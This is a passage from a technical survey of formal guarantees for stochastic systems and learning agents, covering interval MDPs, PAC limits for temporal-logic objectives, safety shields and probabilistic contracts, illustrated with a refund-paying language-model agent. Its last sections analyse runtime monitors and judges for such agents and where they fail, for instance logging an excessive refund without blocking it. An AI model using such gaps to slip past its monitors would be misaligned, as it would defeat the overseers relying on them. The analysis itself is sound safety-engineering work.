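*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to systems with known physics that must reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. A certified policy prescribes a range of control inputs instead of a single one, and a second controller picks the best-performing input within that range while the system runs. A wider range gives the second controller more choice, but it also gives the adversary more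 options.

| System | Cells | Guarantee, single input | Guarantee, narrow range | Guarantee, widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and velocity) | 441 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.898 |
| Mountain car | 50,400 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.744 |
| Dubins car (steered vehicle) | 4,400 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.121 |

On the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the narrow range cut the average cost by 52.8% and barely lowered the guarantee. On the Dubins car, the guarantee was 0.992 with a range slightly narrower than the widest one, but fell to 0.121 with the widest. The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of success, not an estimate of it, so the drop may come largely from the method's cautious bounds. Widening the range doesn't always lower the cost. The narrow range lowered it the most on the mountain car, and on the Dubins car the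 cost was about 8% higher with the widest range than with a single input.

When the physics is unknown, the analyst needs samples and a limit on how abruptly the system's behavior can change between nearby states. The software tool *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) limits this with a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how far apart two nearby starting points can end up after one step. Without such a limit, a sample would carry no information about the points around it. The tool needs only this constant and a simulator that it can restart from any state. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to compute a policy and a lower bound λ on the policy's true probability of success. The bound holds with a confidence level the user chooses.

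Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, also estimate the Lipschitz constant from data. They use each observation to inform the estimates at nearby points. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$ for n samples and d state variables. Halving it therefore takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 128 times as much with four. Their bound on the final error also grows in proportion to the horizon and the number of cells.

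In a test with heavy-tailed noise and 10,000 to 50,000 samples, their method made much smaller errors than intervals built from simple counts. The comparison somewhat favors their method because they computed the simple intervals with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs 500 samples for a precision of 0.1 at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's needs about 184. Their guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning it applies as the data grow, so it doesn't certify a result from a particular sample.

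### Are worst-case sets too pessimistic?

Badings and colleagues point out that a lower bound of zero always satisfies the definition, so a correct guarantee's usefulness depends on how high a bound the method can reach. Critics argue that interval methods are often too conservative. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that (s, a)-rectangularity can produce overly conservative policies, since the adversary may combine worst cases that never occur together. The sampling step makes the results more conservative still. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the margin derived from a Lipschitz constant can admit transitions that never appear in the data.

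One response is to describe the uncertainty more precisely, which DARSY can do by adding a second layer of intervals on blocks of cells. Suppose ten neighbouring cells each receive between 5% and 15% of the probability. Their lower bounds add up to only 50%, so the adversary may send the other half somewhere dangerous. If the data show directly that the block as a whole receives at least 95%, a block-level interval rules this out.

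Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, split the model by state variable instead. On a grid with 20 divisions for each of four variables, a single action can lead to any of 160,000 cells, but the four separate distributions have only 80 entries in total. There are fewer intervals to learn, so each gets a larger share of the permitted error and can be narrower. In tests on five systems, the guarantees were up to 25 percentage points higher than with an ordinary interval MDP built from the same data, and the model used up to 23 times less memory. The method assumes that the noise in each variable is independent, which would not hold if a gust of wind pushed a robot sideways and turned it at the same time.

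A more radical approach is to stop judging by the worst case. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) puts a probability distribution on the unknown parameters and samples from it. For the refund agent, the company could draw 59 of its possible deployment settings at random and check each one. If all 59 meet the requirement, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of settings do. This avoids designing for one extreme setting, but it accepts that up to one setting in 20 may fail. It also only works if the company can sample settings in realistic proportions.

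The analyst can also separate design from certification. In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), the interval MDP is only a heuristic for finding a good policy, so its intervals don't have to contain the true probabilities. A statistical result then certifies the finished policy directly from data. This removes much of the pessimism, because errors in the model can produce a poor policy but can't make the guarantee false.

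For the refund agent, direct certification is about as strong as the interval model. The 300 sessions alone gave a lower bound of about 0.96, and the chain gave 0.957. The model is worth its extra assumptions when the company wants a bound for conditions it hasn't tested. For example, if the company plans to double the session length to 200 turns, it can't get a bound directly from its counts of clean 100-turn sessions. The chain gives a lower bound of 0.917, provided that violations are no more frequent in the later turns.

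## What a learning agent can be guaranteed to learn

Robust value iteration computes a policy from ranges that an analyst has estimated. A reinforcement-learning agent instead finds its policy by trial and error in an MDP whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. Whether the agent can be guaranteed to find a good policy depends largely on whether the requirement has a time limit.

### Objectives and guarantees

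Researchers often state such an agent's task in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL has the same temporal operators as PCTL but no probability operator, so the temporal operators can nest freely. For example, FG *civil* means that from some point on, the agent is always civil. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite run, and the agent aims to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Let V(π) be this probability under the policy π, and V* the highest value any policy can reach.

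A PAC guarantee lets the user choose an error ε and a failure probability η. After N interactions with the environment, the algorithm must return a policy π with

$$P\big[\,V(\pi) \ge V^* - \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \eta.$$

N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/η and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, and the guarantee must hold in every MDP.

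Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. "No breach in the first 100 turns" is finitary. On an endless run, "no breach ever" and "every lapse ends within three turns" are not, even though each lapse has a short deadline. Bhardwaj's contract definition describes a learnable objective because it includes the horizon T, but its PCTL translation omits T, which makes the objective unlearnable if runs never end.

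### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two environments with the same three states: a start, a goal and a trap. The agent has two actions at the start, and it cannot leave the goal or the trap once it gets there.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | to the goal with probability q | to the trap with probability q |
| Second environment | to the trap with probability q | to the goal with probability q |

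Otherwise the agent stays at the start and chooses again. The task is to reach the goal eventually. An agent that always takes the wrong action never succeeds, but one that always takes the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small q is, because it can keep trying forever.

Until the agent first leaves the start, its observations are equally likely in both environments, so it can only guess which one it is in. The action that takes it out of the start leads to the goal in one environment and to the trap in the other. The success probabilities of any policy, even one that mixes actions, therefore add up to 1 across the two environments, so no policy is near-optimal in both when ε is below one half.

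Suppose q is 0.000001 and the agent has 10,000 interactions. The probability that it sees a decisive transition is at most $1-(1-q)^{10{,}000}$, or about 1%. In at least one of the environments, it therefore learns a good policy with a probability of at most about 50.5%. To succeed with probability 1 − η in both, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\eta)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

interactions. For η = 5%, this is about 2.3 million, and with q a thousand times smaller it is 2.3 billion. Whatever N an algorithm fixes in advance, some value of q defeats it. The bound applies even to a learner that can sample any action from any state at will.

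"Always avoid the trap" fails in the same way. In these environments, a run almost surely ends in either the goal or the trap, so avoiding the trap forever has the same probability as reaching the goal. An action that has been harmless 10,000 times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the trap, and over an endless run that outcome becomes nearly certain. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other non-finitary formula by relabelling the states of a slightly larger pair of environments.

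With a time limit, the same ignorance costs almost nothing. If the agent has to avoid the trap for only 100 steps, the wrong action still succeeds with a probability of 0.9999, so either guess is near-optimal. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm whose number of interactions is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{|S|\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2\,|A|\,T^4}{\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

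Here |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, including a record of progress on the formula. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by 8 to 16. The number of states is a worse problem for the refund agent, because a language model's state is the whole conversation, and there are far too many possible conversations to visit them all. The 100-turn requirement is learnable in principle, but this bound helps in practice only if someone can group conversations into a small number of states.

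Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing learning algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules. The test environments included the first of the pair above, with q between 0.1 and 0.001, and a grid with trap cells. As the theorem requires, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time when the decisive transition was rarer. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential, but q fell by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/q would look exponential too. The proved minimum number of interactions grows roughly as 1/q, from 16 at q = 0.1 to about 1,600 at q = 0.001. The experiments don't measure how common such rare transitions are in real tasks.

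### Turning formulas into rewards

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise rewards. The usual objective is a discounted sum, in which a reward received after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ for some γ below 1. PAC algorithms exist for this objective, so an obvious plan is to translate the formula into rewards and run one of them.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that a specification can't, in general, be translated into discounted rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. For "eventually reach the goal", there is an MDP structure in which every discounted reward scheme favours a wrong policy for some transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history, and the proof also adapts to "always avoid".

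For example, suppose the refund agent has to get each dispute settled eventually. An automatic tool settles it on the next turn with probability 0.9 and otherwise closes the case for good. A human reviewer settles it with probability 0.01 per turn and never gives up, so referral always succeeds eventually. The agent receives a reward of 1 on settlement. With γ = 0.99, the tool is worth 0.89 and the reviewer 0.50, so the agent learns to use the tool. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects this, because the tool is then worth 0.90 and the reviewer 0.99. But if the reviewer's rate is 0.0001 per turn, referral is worth 0.50 and the agent again prefers the tool. A suitable γ exists for each rate, but the agent can't choose it without knowing the rate.

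Averaging rewards over an infinite run avoids the need for a discount. Alur and colleagues show that translating "eventually reach" and "always avoid" requirements into average rewards preserves the best policies. However, the long-run average is as fragile as the formulas themselves, because a tiny error in one transition probability can make the worst policy look best. The translation therefore cannot yield a PAC algorithm. They also prove separately that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of "always avoid" requirements.

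The first theorem covers only translations that keep the MDP fixed. When Alur and colleagues allow the translation to modify the MDP, they rule out only translations that also keep near-optimal policies near-optimal and use a bounded number of real steps for each simulated one. They leave open whether a weaker translation could work without knowledge of the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates these results when it cites them as ruling out any reduction to discounted rewards.

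### Four ways out and what they cost

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to fix a horizon T, which the refund requirement already has, but the guarantee then covers nothing after turn T. If the company cares about an endless task, it has to choose a large enough T, and how large depends on the unknown probabilities. In the two environments above with q = 0.000001, even the best policy needs about three million steps to reach the goal with 95% probability, so T would have to be about that large. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm for general LTL whose sample size is polynomial in such a horizon.

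A second possibility is to assume a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, an agent that has tried an action 2,995 times in a state without leaving it can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never leads out. The number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the assumed minimum, which has to be justified. Engineers may be able to do this for a machine with a few known failure modes. A language model can produce some replies with extremely small probabilities, so a useful minimum seems hard to justify.

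Discounting keeps the PAC guarantee but changes the objective, as the dispute example shows. The doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) mentions a 2019 discounted method with an optimality guarantee, but that method's choice of discount factor depends on assumptions about the unknown environment. Another variant gives each temporal operator a random expiry time. If "always" expires with a probability of 0.01 per turn, it lasts through a 100-turn session only 37% of the time.

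Finally, one can give up the finite sample size and ask only that the agent get there in the end. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues works in stages. In stage k, it guesses that no transition has a probability below $2^{-k}$, and it aims for an error of at most $2^{-k}$ with a failure probability of at most $2^{-k}$. The argument has three steps:

- At some stage the guess becomes correct, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee. For a smallest probability of 0.000001, this happens at stage 20.
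- A finite MDP has finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal.
- The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

The agent therefore produces only optimal policies after some finite stage, but nobody can tell from the data when that stage has arrived. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of them, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had a good policy for a long time without evidence that it was good.

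The theorem also does little to explain the quick results. In the proof, the number of simulations depends on a lower bound for the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one simulation. With ten states, two actions, random exploration in 10% of steps and a guess of 0.001 for the smallest transition probability, that bound is about $10^{-43}$. The tested program includes practical adjustments, and its speed is an empirical result for these benchmarks.

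### Staying within a bound while learning

The company needs a policy with at least 95% clean sessions, not a near-optimal one. An agent that refuses every refund already meets this requirement. Once training has stopped, the company can test the final policy on a sample of sessions, as described earlier, regardless of how many states the system has or how poorly the learning algorithm is understood. The theorem of Yang and colleagues does not rule out this kind of certification.

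Neither a learning guarantee nor a final test limits what happens during training, when a live agent might pay out thousands of excessive refunds. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces risky actions as they come up. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, base theirs on a PCTL formula. For a 5% risk over the next ten turns, it would be

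$$P_{\ge 0.95}(G^{\le 10}\, \neg \mathit{breach}).$$

Before each action, the program uses a learned model of the environment to simulate continuations under the current policy. If the estimated probability of staying safe is high enough, the agent takes its chosen action. Otherwise, a cautious backup policy chooses the action. To estimate the probability within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the program needs 738 simulations from a perfect model or 2,952 from a learned one. The learned model must also be accurate to within 0.005 per step in every state, measured as total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event). Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding, which assumes that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known.

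A shield's threshold limits the probability of a breach in each window, not over the whole session. An agent with a 5% chance of a breach in every ten-turn window, the most its shield allows, completes only about 60% ($0.95^{10}$) of its 100-turn sessions without one.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by making the remaining risk part of the state. The agent starts each session with a risk budget, such as 0.05. With each action, it assigns a new budget to every state that might come next, and the average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current one. If an action leads to an easy customer with probability 0.9 and a difficult one with probability 0.1, the agent could assign budgets of 0.02 and 0.32, because 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05. No state's budget may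 be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. Every policy that stays within these budgets keeps the probability of a breach in each session at or below 5%, both during and after training. A thousand training sessions may still contain about 50 breaches, and the method requires known transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

Two newer methods weaken that requirement. *ProSh* (2025) learns an estimate of future safety costs instead of a model. Its guarantee holds up to a slack of γ/(1 − γ) times the error in that estimate, where γ is the discount factor for costs, so the slack disappears only as the estimate converges. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 becomes a slack of almost 0.1.

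*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program learns an interval for each probability and recomputes the shield as the intervals narrow. A cautious shield tends to block actions just because they are untried, so the agent would never find out that they are safe. To prevent this, the agent takes a random action, unchecked by the shield, in 5% of steps.

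The resulting policies are often safer than unshielded ones, but they don't always meet the threshold. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task with a permitted risk of 5%, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of ending unsafely. In most cases the shield found no action within the limit, so it defaulted to the least risky one it had identified. This kept the agent on a well-explored route, even though a safer one might have existed.

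The look-ahead mattered even more. In one task, the agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. In the gravity task, it flew past checkpoints near a gravity well.

| Look-ahead (steps) | Unsafe, two roads | Reward, two roads | Unsafe, gravity | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
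| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

A shield with a look-ahead of three-quarters of the road was no safer than one with a look-ahead of six steps. For the refund agent, the natural look-ahead is the rest of the session.

### Why further learning undoes a certificate

A certificate for a trained agent applies only to the Markov chain that its fixed policy produces. Goodall and Belardinelli define their safety formula over such a chain. Further training changes the policy and therefore the chain, so the old test sessions are not samples from the new chain.

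A small change in behavior can put an agent below its requirement. The refund agent that always looks up its limit has 98.0% clean sessions. Suppose it passes its test, and the company then trains it to reply faster. If it starts to skip the lookup in one turn out of five, its rate of clean sessions falls to 94.5%, below the requirement, even though average customer ratings might go up.

The company could try to extend the certificate to the updated agent by bounding how much the update changes its behavior. If the distribution of each turn's outcomes shifts by at most c in total variation distance, whatever the state, the probability of a clean 100-turn session changes by at most 100c. The 300 logged sessions gave a lower bound of about 0.96, which is 0.01 above the requirement, so c could be at most 0.0001. Nobody knows how to verify such a small limit over every conversation a language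 model might have.

It is more practical to freeze each version and test it again on new sessions, but the risk of a false certificate grows with each test. If each of 20 successive versions falls just short of the requirement and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false certificate is as high as 64%. The company can keep this chance below 5% by allowing an error rate of 2.5% for the first version and halving it for each later version. The first version then needs 72 clean sessions in a row, and the tenth needs 194.

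The alternative is to certify the shield, so that the policy can keep changing. If the shield forces a lookup before every reply, the simple model gives 98.0% clean sessions whatever the agent learns about tone or wording, but only if training leaves the risk after a lookup at 0.0002 per turn. Training could change that risk in a language model, because the weights it adjusts also determine whether the agent respects the limit it has just read. A payment system that rejects any refund above the limit doesn't depend on those weights, so its guarantee holds after every update to the agent.

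## Contracts between stochastic components

The refund agent can respect its limit only if the payment service reports that limit correctly. An assume-guarantee contract writes such a dependency as a pair (A, G), the assumption and the guarantee. Both stand for sets of runs, and a component M satisfies the contract if all its runs that meet the assumption also meet the guarantee:

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

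For the agent, the assumption A could be "the payment service reports the correct limit on every turn" and the guarantee G "no refund exceeds the true limit". The payment service's contract has no assumption and guarantees correct reports. This guarantee satisfies the agent's assumption, so the two contracts together rule out excessive refunds without any remaining assumption about the limit.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. An agent that can tolerate a limit arriving one turn late may therefore replace an agent that needs the limit immediately. A contract is compatible if some environment can meet its assumption, and consistent if some component can satisfy the contract.

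A contract can be consistent even if no agent can ensure that it is satisfied. Suppose the agent's guarantee were "every customer gets a refund and no customer gets one". The contract would still be consistent, because any run in which the service misreports the limit satisfies it, but no agent can make the service misreport.

Engineers also work in the opposite direction. Given a contract for the whole system and a contract for one part, they derive the contract that the missing part must meet, called the quotient. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) proves that if the given contracts use signal temporal logic, the quotient does too.

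### Satisfaction at a level

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adds probabilities to assume/guarantee contracts. It is aimed at manufacturers of cars and aircraft, who buy whole subsystems from suppliers and often discover errors only when they assemble them. A contract divides the inputs that a component doesn't control into random inputs and non-deterministic inputs, which have no probabilities. The contract, not the component, defines the probability distribution of the random inputs. A manufacturer can then ask a supplier for a component that complies in 90% of runs under that distribution.

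A component satisfies the contract at level a if

$$P\big(\{\omega : \text{every run of } M \text{ with random input } \omega \text{ meets } G\}\big) \ge a.$$

The word "every" covers all the non-deterministic choices. Suppose customers' messages are random, and the payment service may be running its old or its new version. The agent makes a mistake with 4% of customers only if the version is old, and with a different 2% only if it is new. At least 96% of sessions are free of mistakes with either version, but the level is 94% because 6% of customers would trigger a mistake under one version or the other. The definition in effect lets an adversary see all of the session's random inputs before choosing the version, whereas the adversary in an MDP sees only the past.

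Delahaye and Caillaud considered measuring the share of time a component complies, but rejected this because two components have to comply at the same moments. That objection seems too strong, because if each complies 90% of the time, they comply simultaneously at least 80% of the time, which is a weaker but still usable guarantee. Their later paper, *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011), covers availability as well as reliability and reduces the checks to standard verification problems.

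All the randomness in the 2008 model comes from the environment, so a language model's random choice of words would have to be treated as an input. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* instead puts probabilistic transitions inside the component. More recently, *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, by Hampus and Nyberg, covers continuous time and continuous states and gives proof rules, illustrated on an automatic emergency brake.

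### When two contracts hold together

Suppose the payment service meets its contract at level a = 0.99 and the agent meets its contract at level b = 0.97. The earlier 2p − 1 guarantee covered two conditions with the same bound p. With different levels, at least one component fails in at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of sessions, so both contracts hold with probability at least

$$1 - (1-a) - (1-b) = a + b - 1,$$

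or 96%. In those sessions the service reports the correct limit and the agent respects it, so the pair meets the 95% requirement. The two levels must refer to the same population of sessions, but the failures need not be independent.

The same sum lets a company divide a requirement between suppliers. In *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, Hampus and Nyberg give the example of a system whose probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. If only a failure of one of two components can cause that state, the company could limit their failure probabilities to 0.02 and 0.029.

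Delahaye and Caillaud's theorem gives the product ab instead, which is 96.03% here. The product is valid even though the components interact, because each level holds whatever the other component does. Each component's success therefore depends only on its own random inputs. The definition of composition requires the two sets of inputs to be separate and independent, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

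If customers' messages are a random input to both components, composition is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose some messages make the service fail in 1% of sessions and others make the agent fail in a different 3%. Both contracts then hold in exactly 96% of sessions, slightly less than the product of 96.03%. The rule a + b − 1 still applies. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise list conditional independence as a separate condition for multiplying the reliabilities of language-model agents.

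Assuming independence gains little when two reliable components must both work, because it raises the guaranteed probability from a + b − 1 to ab, a difference of only (1 − a)(1 − b). The assumption matters much more when only one component has to work. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues prove in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* that at least one of two guarantees holds with probability a + b − ab if the components share no actions. Two refund checks that each work in 99% of sessions would then both fail in 0.01% of sessions, compared with 1% if they always fail together.

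### Bounds on the assumption

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also put a probability bound on the assumption. Their contracts have the form "if A holds with probability at least $p_A$, then G holds with probability at least $p_G$". In their example, a controller has a 0.8 probability of warning a device before shutting it down. The device always powers down correctly if warned, and does so with probability 0.9 if not. It therefore powers down correctly with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. The rule a + b − 1 gives only 0.8, because it counts every missed warning as a failure.

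Checking components separately can save a lot of computation. For one model of a consensus protocol with 150 million states, checking the whole system took about 22 hours, while checking it in parts took just over six minutes and gave the same answer. But the resulting bounds can be very loose. For one version of Zeroconf, a protocol that assigns network addresses, the true worst-case error probability was about one in a billion, and the bound from the separate checks was nearly 10,000 times higher.

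*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends these rules to components whose transition probabilities are uncertain. For robust models, the extended rules require convex uncertainty sets, which contain every mixture of their members, and an adversary that may react to the past. The paper also shows that the rules don't carry over directly if the adversary must choose its probabilities once and keep them.

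The rules also do not hold under a common shortcut that multiplies the components' intervals. Suppose two components each fail on a step with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the intervals gives each of the four joint outcomes a range of 0.16 to 0.36. An adversary could then choose 0.36 for "both fail", 0.32 for "only the first fails" and 0.16 for each of the other two. The first component would then fail with probability 0.68, although its contract limits this to 0.6.

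### From a probability bound to a linear constraint

In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) put the probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee, so a component either satisfies a contract or doesn't, with no probability level attached. They write both parts in stochastic signal temporal logic, whose basic statements have the form P(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p for a measured quantity μ. As in the probabilistic version of the logic described earlier, each bound applies to a single time step.

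Their main method covers linear systems with normally distributed noise, where the next state is a linear function of the present state. Any linear quantity μ is then normally distributed too, with some mean m and standard deviation s, and

$$P(\mu \le 0) \ge p \quad\text{exactly when}\quad m + z_p\, s \le 0,$$

where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.95 it is 1.645. Suppose a battery's charge must be at least 0.3 with probability 0.95, and its predicted charge has a standard deviation of 0.02. Its mean charge must then be at least 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.333.

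The mean m depends linearly on the control inputs, but s is the length of a vector, the square root of a sum of squares, which makes the problem slow to solve. Li and colleagues replace the length with the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is never smaller, or with that sum divided by √n for n entries, which is never larger. For the vector (3, 4), the length is 5 and the two substitutes are 7 and 4.95. When p is above 0.5, a design that passes with the larger value meets the bound, and one that fails with the smaller value does not. If a design fails with the larger value but passes with the smaller, the method gives no answer until the analyst tightens the approximation. Checking refinement for a system with 100 state variables took about 20 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time needed with the exact formula.

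Their consistency check has the weakness described earlier. In their first example, the contract assumes that a variable starts between 1 and 2, so any starting value outside this range is enough to make the contract consistent.

The larger example is a controller that connects an aircraft's generators and batteries to its electrical loads. The contract assumes an initial battery charge between 20% and 100% and at least two working generators out of three. It guarantees, among other things, a charge of at least 30% with probability 0.95 at each of the next 20 steps. It also requires a battery that starts at 25% or less to reach 40% within five steps, again with probability 0.95.

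The software produced a controller that took 0.05 seconds on average to compute a plan. In simulations, one generator failed at second 34. A fast backup controller immediately connected the spare generator and switched off some loads, and at second 40 the main controller found an arrangement that powered all the loads again. At every step, the charge was above 30% in more than 95% of 500 simulated runs.

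These simulations used the same normal distributions as the design, so they are evidence that the controller works in the model, but not that real demand follows the model. Each bound covers a single step. The union bound gives no guarantee for a whole run of 20 steps, because it only limits the probability of a violation to 20 × 0.05 = 1.

### How the assumption changes the bound

A run that breaks the assumption usually counts as satisfying the contract, just as sessions without an excessive request could count as successes under the conditional refund rule. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract in this way, as the probability that "A implies G" is true. If this probability is a and the assumption holds in a share r of runs, then the guarantee holds in at least

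$$1 - \frac{1-a}{r}$$

of the runs in which the assumption holds. For a contract satisfied with probability 0.95, this gives:

| Runs in which the assumption holds | Of those, runs certain to meet the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

A supplier can therefore raise the stated probability by adding assumptions, for example that the customer is polite and makes only one request per session. The company should ask how often these assumptions hold before it accepts the stated probability.

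An assumption can also turn out to be false after the contract is written. In Delahaye and Caillaud's example, engineers assume that a certain fault never happens, then find that it can. Delahaye and Caillaud propose multiplying the old level by a refinement level, the probability that an input is safe under the new contract given that it is safe under the old one. An input is safe here if the contract allows every possible response to it.

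Their theorem for this step doesn't hold in general. Suppose both contracts allow any reply to 1% of customers, but for the rest the old contract requires an email and the new one requires a phone call. An agent that always sends emails meets the old contract at level 1. The refinement level is also 1, because it is calculated only over the 1% of customers for whom the old contract allows every reply. The theorem therefore implies that the agent meets the new contract at level 1, but it actually meets it at level 0.01.

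It is safer to subtract the probability that an assumption fails from the guaranteed level. If the payment service and the agent avoid excessive refunds at level 0.96 assuming no network outage, and outages affect at most 2% of sessions, then at least 94% of all sessions have no excessive refunds. This guarantee is below the company's requirement, although neither component has changed.

A change in the random inputs has a similar effect. In the example with two versions of the payment service, if the share of customers who cause mistakes with the old version grows from 4% to 7%, the agent's level falls from 94% to 91%. In general, if the distribution of whole-session inputs shifts by c in total variation distance, the level can fall by up to c.

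Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, treat "no distribution shift" as an assumption that engineers should state and test like any other. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, and found that authors often describe sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely state what they assume about neural networks. The 2008 contract at least requires its writer to state the input distribution, so the company can compare it with the messages customers actually send.

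## Behavioural contracts for language-model agents

Guarantees for a language-model agent are harder to write and check than a requirement that a battery's charge be above 30%, which takes one measurement to verify. Developers instruct the agent in ordinary language, which leaves much of the intended behaviour unspecified. The agent's state includes the whole conversation, so nobody can list every state in which a rule applies. Many rules also concern the meaning of a reply, which a program can't check by comparing a number with a threshold.

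Developers therefore use a classifier or another language model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one turn in a thousand, only 90.5% of 100-turn sessions appear clean for an agent that never breaks a rule, so the agent fails the 95% requirement.

Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that written requirements also tend to describe only the case in which everything works. Suppose the payment service times out when the refund agent asks for its limit. If the agent treats the missing answer as a limit of zero, it refuses a legitimate refund, and if it assumes there is no limit, it may pay too much. Song's contracts distinguish a lookup that failed from one that found nothing. When required evidence is missing, the agent may only abstain or pass the case to a human.

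### The contract and its enforcement loop

Bhardwaj's agent contract has four kinds of clause. For the refund agent, they could be:

- **Preconditions**, which must hold before the session starts: the customer has logged in, and the payment service has supplied a limit.
- **Invariants**, which concern the state at every step: no other customer's data appears in the conversation (hard), and the tone is civil (soft).
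- **Governance rules**, which concern actions: no refund exceeds the limit (hard), and replies stay within a length budget (soft).
- **Recovery actions**, which respond to soft violations: the agent rewrites an uncivil reply, or a human takes over.

The (p, δ, k) requirement described earlier then sets how often the agent must comply and how quickly it must recover.

Bhardwaj's software, AgentAssert, checks all the rules on every turn. It updates the compliance scores, sends alerts, tries to recover from soft violations and resets the attempt counter of any rule that holds again. For example, if the agent writes a rude reply, the judge marks the tone rule as broken, and AgentAssert calls the model again with the name of the rule and an instruction to correct the reply. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the second reply replaced the first, and AgentAssert allowed one retry per turn.

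If the agent commits a hard violation, such as granting 230 dollars against a limit of 200, the program logs it but doesn't attempt recovery or stop the payment. One of Bhardwaj's hypotheses is that the monitor blocks bad actions before they reach the user, but the loop used in the experiments has no such step. A company that wants to prevent excessive refunds needs a check that runs before the payment tool is called.

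By default, soft violations only trigger an alert, so the company has to supply the correction itself. Bhardwaj reports an overhead below 10 milliseconds per action. That figure almost certainly excludes calls to a language-model judge, which Bhardwaj lists as a separate source of cost and delay.

### The drift score

Bhardwaj also wants a warning before the agent breaks a rule. The drift score combines the share of rules broken with a measure of how unusual the agent's recent actions are:

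$$D(t) = w_c\,\big(1-C(t)\big) + w_d\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_{\text{observed}},\, P_{\text{reference}}\big).$$

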